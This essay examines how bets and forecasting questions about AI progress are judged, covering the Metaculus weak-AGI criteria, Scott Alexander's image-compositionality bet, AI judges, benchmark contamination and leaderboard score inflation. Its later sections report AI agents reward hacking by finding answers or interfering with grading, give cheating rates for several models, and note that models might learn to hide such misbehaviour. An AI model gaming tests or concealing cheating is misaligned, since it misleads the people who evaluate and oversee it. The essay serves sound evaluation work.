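The rules require one system to pass all four parts, but the three that seemed to be done by February 2026 were credited to three different models. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, saying that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. That left only the Atari game. Whether each of the three parts was passed is also less settled than his list suggests.

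A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun whose meaning depends on common sense. In "The lorry couldn't go under the bridge because it was too tall", "it" is the lorry, but if the last word is "low", "it" is the bridge. Each puzzle has two possible answers, so a system that can solve 80% of them and guesses the rest would score 90% on average. OpenAI reported scores of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4 on Winogrande, the data set that the question names as an example. Later models have almost certainly passed 90%. This part of the question still works well as a test because anyone can run the data set, though models may have been trained on the answers.

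Anthony asked in *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* whether there would be significant progress at that year's contest. The 72 forecasters gave it a 33% chance, and the question resolved as ambiguous.

The SAT part requires a score at the 75th percentile, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016, far below the level of an IMO medallist. The system must also have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. That was a sensible precaution in 2020, when a developer might have trained a small model specially for the exam. But modern language models train on much of the public internet, which contains many SAT papers and discussions of them, and developers rarely publish a full list of their training data. Read strictly, the condition could disqualify a system that proves new theorems because its training data included ten or more SAT exams. Metaculus could sensibly drop the condition and use newly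 written questions of the same kind.

### The Loebner prize

Hugh Loebner founded his yearly Turing test contest in 1990. Its silver medal was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in typed conversation, and nobody ever won it. The contest also gave a prize each year to the most humanlike program, however poor it was. After the first event, Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the contest a publicity stunt. It was also fragile as an institution, and in 2004 and 2005 it was held in Loebner's apartment.

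The Loebner Prize contest was last held in 2019. Its format that year was dramatically different, according to the 2023 forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*. In September 2021, when the contest was no longer running, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked for the date of the award. Five people answered, and their median forecast was July 2031. The question resolved as ambiguous 33 days after it opened.

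The weakly general AI question remained usable without the old contest because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal, and anyone can hold one. But somebody has to decide which features of the contest matter. Metaculus' administrators looked at past transcripts, saw that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schemas, and concluded that the test should be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges.

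This reading weakens the case for GPT-4.5, whose judges weren't chosen for their knowledge of AI. A resolver who accepts ordinary judges would count this part as done, but one who follows the administrators would want a new test. Metaculus faced a similar decision on its question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which closed with a forecast of 60% from 791 forecasters and wasn't resolved right away.

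### *Montezuma's Revenge* with the game paused

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores a pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding traps. The game became a well-known challenge for AI in the 2010s because a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, so programs that learn by trial and error got little feedback. As AI research shifted to language models, interest in the game faded, and companies had little reason to test new models on it.

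In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra played the game in a set-up that paused play while the model computed its next action. Whether such a run meets the Metaculus criteria depends on several details.

The pause probably doesn't break the 100-hour limit. "The equivalent of" real-time play most naturally refers to time on the game's clock, so at 60 frames a second the limit is 21.6 million frames. But the pause might break the rule about standard controls, because the Atari 2600 console had no pause button. Pausing also makes the game easier, since a person has to time each jump while the traps keep moving. The limit seems to have been meant to test how quickly a system learns, in which case pausing is harmless, but if the aim was to test whether the system can play like a person, pausing should disqualify the run.

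Another Astra run shows why the choice of clock matters. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast, CozyBlaze, had the model play the puzzle game *Portal*, also with pauses. The full run took about 24 hours, but a video with the thinking removed lasts about two hours. At that ratio, 100 hours of play in *Montezuma's Revenge* would take 1,200 hours, or 50 days. A run could therefore be well within the limit in game time while far exceeding it in real time.

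The *Portal* run gave Astra information about the player's position as well as screenshots. The same help in *Montezuma's Revenge* would break the rule that the system must learn from the screen. For a paused run to count, its operator should publish what the model received, which buttons it could press, how many frames it played across all attempts and which rooms it entered. An impressive run that entered only 23 rooms would still fail.

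The word "learn" is also unclear for a model that may have read walkthroughs of the game. The rules limit the hours of play but not what the model may have read beforehand. Whoever wrote them probably imagined a program that started with no knowledge of the game. A strict resolver might ask for a modified version with rearranged rooms, but the criteria don't require one, and adding that requirement now would change the question.

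### How the bundle delays the date

A question that requires four things can't resolve until the last of them happens. If each has an 80% chance of happening by a certain date and they are independent, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The true figure would be higher because better AI helps with all of them, but it can't exceed the chance of the least likely one.

Forecasters have disagreed about which part that is. The 2023 forum post named the Turing test because it is the only part whose judges try to make the system fail. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. According to Mollick, only *Montezuma's Revenge* was left. If the paused run counts, the Turing test may again keep the question from resolving, because GPT-4.5's pass doesn't count for Astra.

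Each part also adds a chance of rejection on a technicality. If a resolver has a 10% chance of finding fault with the evidence for each part, the chance of a problem with at least one of four parts is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴).

A bundle can also be decided by any one of its parts. Polymarket's *Nothing ever happens AI edition* resolved no if any of five AI events happened between 19 September and the end of 2025. If five independent events each have a 10% chance, there is a 41% chance that at least one happens. Here too, one part was badly chosen, because "AI wins IMO gold medal" was included after that year's contest had ended in July.

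The median forecast for weakly general AI has moved later even as AI has improved. It was once 18 October 2025, was 11 December 2026 in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, and had reached 17 October 2027 by late October 2025. The more likely explanation is that forecasters noticed how strict the remaining conditions were and how few people were trying to meet them, though they may have become more pessimistic about AI. The date that journalists quote as a forecast of general AI therefore partly depends on when forecasters expect someone to test the same model on an old video game and an expert Turing test.

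The question was still open in mid-2026, when the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. About 1,800 forecasters had contributed, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. A better design would give each part its own date and verdict, so that forecasters could see which one was causing the delay. Requiring any three of the four parts would also help, because a single lapsed contest or neglected game could no longer delay the resolution. If each part independently had an 80% chance of being met, this change would raise the chance of meeting the criteria from 41% to 82%.

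## Choosing who decides whether the test was passed

The IMO has its own graders, but most bets on AI don't. Someone has to judge whether the system's output meets the criteria, and honest people can disagree about the same output. In Scott Alexander's bet on AI pictures, for example, one set of pictures got two different scores, and a third judge made the final ruling.

### Five prompts, ten pictures each

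In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at *compositionality*, which means putting the right attributes on the right objects. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox in lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this within months. Vitor, a reader of his blog, thought it would take real understanding of the world, and they bet $100. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image model of the day five prompts:

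- **Raven:** a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- **Cat:** a factory scene in oils, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- **Llama:** digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- **Fox:** a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- **Farmer:** pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

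The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts had at least one image that was correct "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known in AI circles, would decide.

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory without waiting for 2025, having judged that Google's Imagen passed three of the five prompts. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate AI output, had ten raters judge the same pictures. By their ratings, Imagen clearly passed only one prompt. Alexander withdrew his claim and apologised to Vitor in a note preserved on the fan-wiki page *Edwin Chen*.

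| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 (cat) |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 (cat, farmer) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 |

### What the judges disagreed about

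Imagen would not generate people, so Alexander replaced them with robots in the prompts. He later wrote that the bettors had agreed to this, though it isn't in the terms he published. The change made it hard to judge whether an image showed a farmer. Alexander counted a robot in a little hat, partly because he thought requiring a robot had made the task harder. None of the raters saw a farmer, and they didn't think the robot was in a cathedral. Alexander had changed the prompt and then given the model credit for the added difficulty, which is a good reason not to let a party to a bet judge it alone.

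The llama picture had a round object near the animal's tail. Five of the ten raters accepted the picture. Others thought the object was a globe, or that the robot might be holding it. Nobody had said how many raters had to agree, and the score depends on that number. If more than half must accept an image, Imagen passes one prompt. If half is enough, it passes two. If all ten must agree, it passes none, because one rater rejected even the best cat picture. Alexander needed three passes, so he lost under all of these rules, but in a closer case the result would have depended on which rule was chosen.

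Basketballs are orange, so "red" was an unlucky choice. Most raters in 2022 thought Imagen's balls looked orange. In 2025 Gwern accepted ChatGPT's ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people judge colours relative to the light. Someone measuring the pixels might have called it orange. The other four prompts were enough for Alexander to win, but asking for a purple ball would have avoided the problem.

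The "in every particular" requirement also makes small differences in strictness add up. The raven prompt has at least five details to check. A rater who recognises each correct detail 95% of the time would accept a perfect picture only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

### Describing a picture without seeing the prompt

People who know what a picture is supposed to show are likely to see it there, so Surge AI also asked raters to describe some of the pictures without telling them the prompt. One rater described the llama's bell as being around its neck, and another said it was hanging from its snout.

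This method mattered more in January 2024, when *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reported on two newer models. Midjourney got none of its 50 images right. DALL·E 3 passed two prompts and came close on the fox prompt. In one fox picture, a describer saw red lipstick, but the fox was floating in front of the astronaut. In another, the astronaut was holding the fox, but one person took the red at its mouth for a cherry and another for its tongue. If either picture had passed, DALL·E 3 would have passed three prompts.

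The descriptions support Chen's verdict on the lipstick, because people who saw a cherry had looked at the right spot and seen something else. When a description omits a detail, that is weaker evidence that the picture lacks it. In 2022 nobody who described the cat picture mentioned a factory or wrote that the robot was looking at the cat, yet raters who knew the prompt passed the picture easily. A better method would be to hide the prompt and ask direct questions, such as "What is at the end of the llama's tail?"

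Surge AI described its staff as AI optimists and expected Alexander to win by 2025, so its strictness didn't come from doubts about AI. But it sells human evaluation, so it had some interest in showing that careful raters catch what casual viewers miss.

### How much the best-of-ten rule helps

The rule asks for one good image in ten, which is generous. If a model gets each image right with probability p, its chance of at least one success in ten is q = 1 − (1 − p)^10. To win, it needs this for at least three of the five prompts:

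P(win) = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

For p = 10%, q is about 65%, and the chance of winning is about 77%.

| Images the model gets right | Wins with ten images per prompt | Wins with one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 50% |

The rule magnifies the judge's mistakes in the same way. If a model gets every picture wrong but the judge accepts 5% of them, the model still wins 32% of the time. A test that allows many attempts therefore needs a judge who rarely accepts a bad one.

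The terms also let Alexander choose the best model after seeing the pictures. In 2022 he tried four. If four models each got 5% of images right, at least one would win about 79% of the time. But he kept to the limit of ten images, and credited Google's PARTI with only two prompts although its eleventh picture would have earned it a third.

These figures assume that all the prompts were equally hard, which they weren't. DALL·E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right in 2024, or 22%. If it had been right 22% of the time on every prompt, it would have won more than 99% of the time, but it lost because nine of the 11 correct images were of cats.

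By June 2025 it no longer mattered how generous the rule was. Alexander reports that ChatGPT got all five prompts right on the first try. A model that gets 10% of images right would do this once in 100,000 attempts. Five first-try successes suggest a true success rate of at least about 55% on these prompts, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%.

### Forecasting the judge

After the first dispute, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win by the end of 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. The figure on prediction markets was 62%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The question and the markets both resolved no after Chen's report, and some traders were furious with him.

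A forecast has to account for the judge's decision as well as the model's ability. Suppose a trader is 95% sure that some model will produce pictures that satisfy an ordinary viewer, and 65% sure that Chen will agree if it does. If Chen would never pass a model that an ordinary viewer would fail, the trader should pay about 62% (0.95 × 0.65). Another trader might trust Chen completely but give the models only a 62% chance. Both would pay the same price, so a reader who wants to know how good image models will be can't tell which belief the price reflects.

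The 90% forecast is harder to excuse, because it requires at least 90% confidence in both. Chen's strictness was public by the time the question opened in December 2022, and his raters had already given one point where Alexander gave three.

Publishing graded examples before the question opens helps forecasters learn a judge's standard. A drafter can also choose a task that needs less judgement. Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) asked for images of a building with a neon sign reading "Pizza", and at least 10 of 20 had to be right. Almost anyone can check the spelling. A model with a 10% success rate would pass fewer than one in 100,000 such tests.

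The market's creator ran the tests himself, however. He could test as often as once a day, and a single pass before the deadline would resolve the market as yes. A model that spells the word correctly 40% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing one test, but a 94% chance of passing at least one of ten. The number of tests he chose to run could therefore have mattered more than how he judged each result, although the market resolved no.

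### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but thought it was a bad one. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objects that success on a few prompts doesn't show that AI has mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. The same ChatGPT model failed four times in a row when Marcus asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

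Alexander had already answered part of this in his victory post. He included a harder prompt that ChatGPT got wrong, in which the lipsticked fox also holds a ball and a newspaper and has a raven on its shoulder. He thought the model was struggling like a person who hears a long prompt once and has to remember it all. On this view, people are much better at the task but aren't doing anything different in kind, and a model that could draw one part at a time and check its work would probably close the gap. He admitted he couldn't prove this.

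Marcus is right that five prompts can't show mastery of compositionality. Alexander's 2022 post expressly didn't claim that Imagen had fully mastered it, though the 2025 post describes the bet as being about mastery. But Vitor had predicted that solving the problem would require something close to human-level AI, and he accepted these prompts as a test of that. The result therefore counts against his prediction even if it doesn't show mastery. Having Gwern write new prompts of the same kind on the day of the test would have been a fairer test of breadth.

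Marcus offered to bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That bet also needs a judge, because someone would have to decide who searches, for how long, and whether borderline cases count as failures.

### Comparing the possible resolvers

| Resolver | Cost | Likely bias | If unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties | Nothing | Money and pride | The bet stalls |
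| A named third person | A few hours, often as a favour | Personal taste and strictness | A named deputy takes over |
| A panel | Several people's fees, and time to assemble them | Whoever picks the members | The remaining members decide, if the rules allow it |
| A platform's staff | Nothing for the bettors | Literal readings; little time per question | A colleague can usually step in |
| Trained raters | Often hundreds of dollars or more | The firm's habits and instructions | Another firm can follow the same instructions |
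| A published source | Nothing | Its publisher's own purposes | The question usually defaults to no |
| The developer's statement | Nothing | The company's interests | Silence may hide a success or a failure |
| A language model | Very little | Errors that all its verdicts share | A newer version may judge differently |

The parties to a bet are better first judges than they might seem, provided neither can decide the result alone. Most outcomes are clear, and parties who agree don't need an outside judge. Alexander's bet worked this way. After an outsider disagreed, one party gave way despite his interest in winning, because he had a reputation to protect.

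Naming one person as the judge is easy, but the question may go unresolved if that person is unavailable. In late 2024 Alexander thought Imagen 3 had met three prompts and tried to reach Chen, who didn't answer. The bet could still be settled because its original terms had named Gwern. A forecasting question for 2024 that required Chen to be satisfied would have had no one to resolve it. A panel depends less on any one person, but someone has to choose its members. Marcus and Brundage must both accept the judges, so either of them can delay the choice, whereas Kurzweil and Kapor can each fill one seat alone.

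A platform's moderators can follow up on questions that their creators haven't resolved. Manifund, a charitable funding site, reports that a volunteer moderator on Manifold resolved many hundreds of closed markets around the end of a year and chased their creators for clarification. Evaluators later valued his work at a median of $400, or about a dollar per market. That is excellent value for questions with obvious answers, but it wouldn't pay for someone to spend an afternoon judging 50 pictures.

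Trained raters do have that time, but they have to be paid. If five raters each spend two minutes per image on 50 images at $20 an hour, they cost about $167, more than Alexander and Vitor's stake. Judging longer work takes far more effort. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that testing AI on Epoch AI's own tasks took more work than most standard benchmarks.

A published source costs nothing to use because someone else has already done the judging, but they did it for other readers. The source may also never appear, as with the reader test in Manifold's *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight*.

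Developers' statements are the quickest evidence and often the only evidence about unreleased models. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?* relied on what "OpenAI and commentators" generally thought. OpenAI was unlikely to call its new product worse than its old one, so the verdict would have rested on unnamed commentators. Developers can also revise published numbers, as The Next Web reported OpenAI did with five metrics after launching Astra, so criteria should specify which version counts. When crossing a threshold would bring restrictions, developers are biased toward saying their model hasn't crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that its new model hadn't crossed a biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have crossed it.

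For the image bet, a combination would have worked well:

> By 1 May 2025 the bettors choose one model, without having seen its pictures for these prompts. On 1 June a person with no stake in the bet runs each prompt ten times and keeps all 50 images. A refusal counts as a failed image. If the bettors agree on the result, it stands. If they don't, five raters who haven't seen the prompts answer fixed questions about each disputed image. A detail is correct if at least four of the five answers match the prompt, and an image passes if every detail is correct. Gwern decides whether an answer matches. If he can't do so within 30 days, a deputy both bettors approved in advance takes over. If the deputy can't either, nobody pays.

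With ten disputed images, the raters would cost about $33 instead of $167.

### Language models as judges

A language model could have rated all 50 pictures for much less than that, and could rate thousands more. The best evidence on whether to trust such verdicts comes from the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and web apps. People decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of a professional's.

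In July 2026 the index's organisers tried replacing those people with an AI judge. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the judge scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. People had accepted 6.3% and 8.3% of the models' projects, so the judge's figures were roughly 19% and 21%. The judge still ranked the models correctly, so a bet on which was better would have resolved correctly, but a bet on whether either would reach 10% would have paid the wrong side.

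Dividing the scores by three wouldn't be a safe correction. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) notes that the organisers had calibrated the judge on older models, and its errors grew when the work came from newer ones. Like the systems it was judging, the judge also wasn't good at using professional software. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, although its 3D model had flaws that anyone who opened it could see.

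An AI judge could still save labour as a first filter. If it accepts 45 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and people accept 15, the people need to open only those 45, plus a sample of the rejects to check that the judge isn't rejecting good work. This is less safe if the system being tested has learned what AI judges rate highly. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing such work, whether or not the user wanted it.

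Judging research ideas is harder, because there may be no file to check for the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 was only just above chance and most other models weren't clearly above it.

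Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Anyone who uses a model as a resolver should run both orders and decide in advance what happens if the verdicts differ. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that inspired it, even though their instructions warned against this.

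The researchers had trouble agreeing as well. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Talking with a partner didn't help overall, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgements a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion, and 77% after the benchmark also dropped pairs with similar scores. Unlike a benchmark, a bet usually can't discard the cases on which people disagree, because those are the cases that need a judge.

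This also took a lot of work, about 90 hours in total, or nearly an hour for every usable pair. Four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every group of five questions, and there were 45 questions. That still left only about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* thought this was too little time for a considered opinion, and that the models also had too few resources, since they used few words of reasoning and had no web search.

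In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, scores on the test have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models, and have dropped below chance. He suggests that the models may have a different philosophy of research. A score well below 50% would fit that, because a model choosing at random should agree with people about half the time. But the test only measures agreement with people, so it can't show whether the people or the model chose the better proposal.

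*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results, so it needs no judge of taste. Models and human experts design experiments for eight research problems, a separate AI agent writes the code, and the score depends on how much computing each designer's experiments need to reach a given result. Compared with the best expert on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing, a factor of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is compatible with the low scores on TASTE, because designing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. Someone betting on AI "research taste" would need to specify which skill they mean. Scoring results also takes a lot of computing. Each *TasteVal* run can use 40 hours on a high-end AI chip, and settling TASTE's comparisons the same way would mean carrying out its 50 research proposals.

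## How a test can be passed without the ability it stands for

A careful resolver can still reach a misleading verdict, because a test score may overstate what the system can do. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or its developer may have published only the best of many scores. Some systems cheat during the test. Unless the drafter anticipated these problems, such a result can meet the criteria as written, and the resolver then has to answer yes.

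### Leaked answers and faulty tests

For a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether AI could do software engineering. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a real issue that programmers fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It never sees the tests used to check whether its code works.

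In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had put the set together itself, with three experts reviewing every task. Its new audit covered the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

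They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix with a different function name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features outside the description. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs.

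While these faults penalise good programmers, contamination helps models that have memorised the original fix. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, but the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models for contamination on every task, with up to 15 turns per model. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

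The two problems together make a high pass mark misleading. A perfect programmer who couldn't guess the unstated requirements would pass only 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95%, or 475 tasks, by June 2026 (Digital Applied, 2026), so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have worked out some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, but it could also have remembered the answers. A 90% pass mark would therefore have favoured models that had seen the fixes.

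The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that would accept a wrong fix. OpenAI did find such tests when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the problem they cited most often was that an incomplete fix could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

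Before adopting a benchmark, a drafter should have someone check a sample of the tasks that models pass as well as those they fail. If that isn't possible, the pass mark should at least be low enough for a system to reach it without passing any faulty tasks.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with a formula similar to the one used for chess ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best score.

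Picking the highest-scoring variant inflates the score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score includes some random error, and the highest score usually belongs to a variant whose error happened to be positive. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of two scores is on average 0.56σ too high, the best of 10 is 1.54σ too high, and the best of 27 is about 2σ too high.

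Singh and colleagues measured the effect by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points, which implies a σ of about 11. More votes shrink the errors, so the table also shows a σ of 5.

| Identical variants tested | Average overstatement, σ = 11 | Average overstatement, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
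| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 11 points |

The study's simulation suggested gains of up to about 100 points. Arena replied that this number depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary, and that its own analysis gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That matches the last row for a σ of 5. Arena also argues in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the study mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

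Arena is probably right about the size of the effect. It is also right that choosing a better variant is legitimate, but only if the developer then releases it. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick rose to second place, and users wondered why it seemed worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* relays a likely reason: the leaderboard version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one people could use.

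A small overstatement of a model's score can still decide a bet on its rank. A model that leads another by 22 points wins only about 53% of their match-ups. Few users would notice that difference, but several other models can rank between the two.

Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score, including those of private variants. The lead author works at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the proposal would apply to Cohere too. If a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, Arena labels the released model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. The new votes are unbiased because nobody used them to choose the variant. However, if 3,000 old votes overstate a score by 11 points and the leaderboard pools them with 2,000 new ones, the combined score is still about 7 points too high, so a bet should use only the new votes.

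### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, without using the test items themselves. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts like those on the Arena leaderboard. The version trained without leaderboard data won 23.5% of its comparisons. The version trained on a mixture with 70% leaderboard data won 49.9%, but improved little on other kinds of tasks. Arena objects that an AI judges ArenaHard, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. That is a fair defence of the leaderboard, but the experiment still shows that a benchmark score can double without a similar gain in general skill.

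New problems are a good way to detect memorised answers. Suppose a model scores 90% on 300 public problems and 75% on 300 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. With only 30 new problems, the standard error would be about 8 points and the gap could be luck. The new problems might also just be harder. To check, the tester can give both sets to people, or to a model that is older than the public set. If their scores also drop by 15 points, the gap isn't suspicious.

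New items in the same style won't expose a model that has practised that style, so the tester needs a different kind of test of the same ability. For example, the two models that top Epoch AI's index of benchmark results were among those that missed Hong's standard for employees. This suggests that a bet about useful work should require success on two dissimilar tests. It isn't evidence that anyone trained for the benchmarks, because real work also involves things that benchmarks leave out.

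### Cheating during the test

AI agents that can run code and use tools sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the answers or interfering with the grading. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, thinks models often learn it in training, when they are rewarded for passing a check whether or not they did the work.

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates in the second column below. The last column shows what a system could score on another test if it could honestly do 40% of the tasks, cheated on the rest at the rate in the second column, and was never caught.

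| Model | Cheating rate | Score of a system with a true ability of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 42% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 78% |

The last column is a worst case, because many tests offer fewer opportunities to cheat and some attempts fail. Even the low rates matter, though. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that the target should be very close to 0%, since agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models did badly on the tracker.

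When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it detected cheating (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
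| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

A bet on a time horizon of at least 24 hours would lose under METR's usual rule but win under the other two. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is the best default, because it never gives credit for work that the system didn't do. But it can understate ability, since a system that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Fixing the loophole and running the task again would show whether it could.

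Models from more than one developer have cheated, and on more than one kind of test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's study of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules.

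The best way to catch cheating is to read the logs, and a language model can do most of the reading. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a set of programming problems that were easy to cheat on and compared several ways of detecting cheating. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little. NIST, the US standards institute, also used an automated tool to search old logs, but had people confirm each case of successful cheating and warned that the tool might have missed some cases.

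Models often explain what they are doing when they cheat, which makes the cheating easier to detect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Kunvar Thaman's finding, from tests of 13 models, that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. This may not last. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A very low measured rate of cheating can therefore mean that a model is more honest or that its cheating is harder to detect.

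### Reports that claim too much

When an AI system is given a research task, it usually writes the report on its own results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

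On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the gains that the task allowed, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. A bet that an AI would achieve "at least a quarter of the human gain" could have been judged true or false on Sol's result, because the wording doesn't specify whether to adjust for time.

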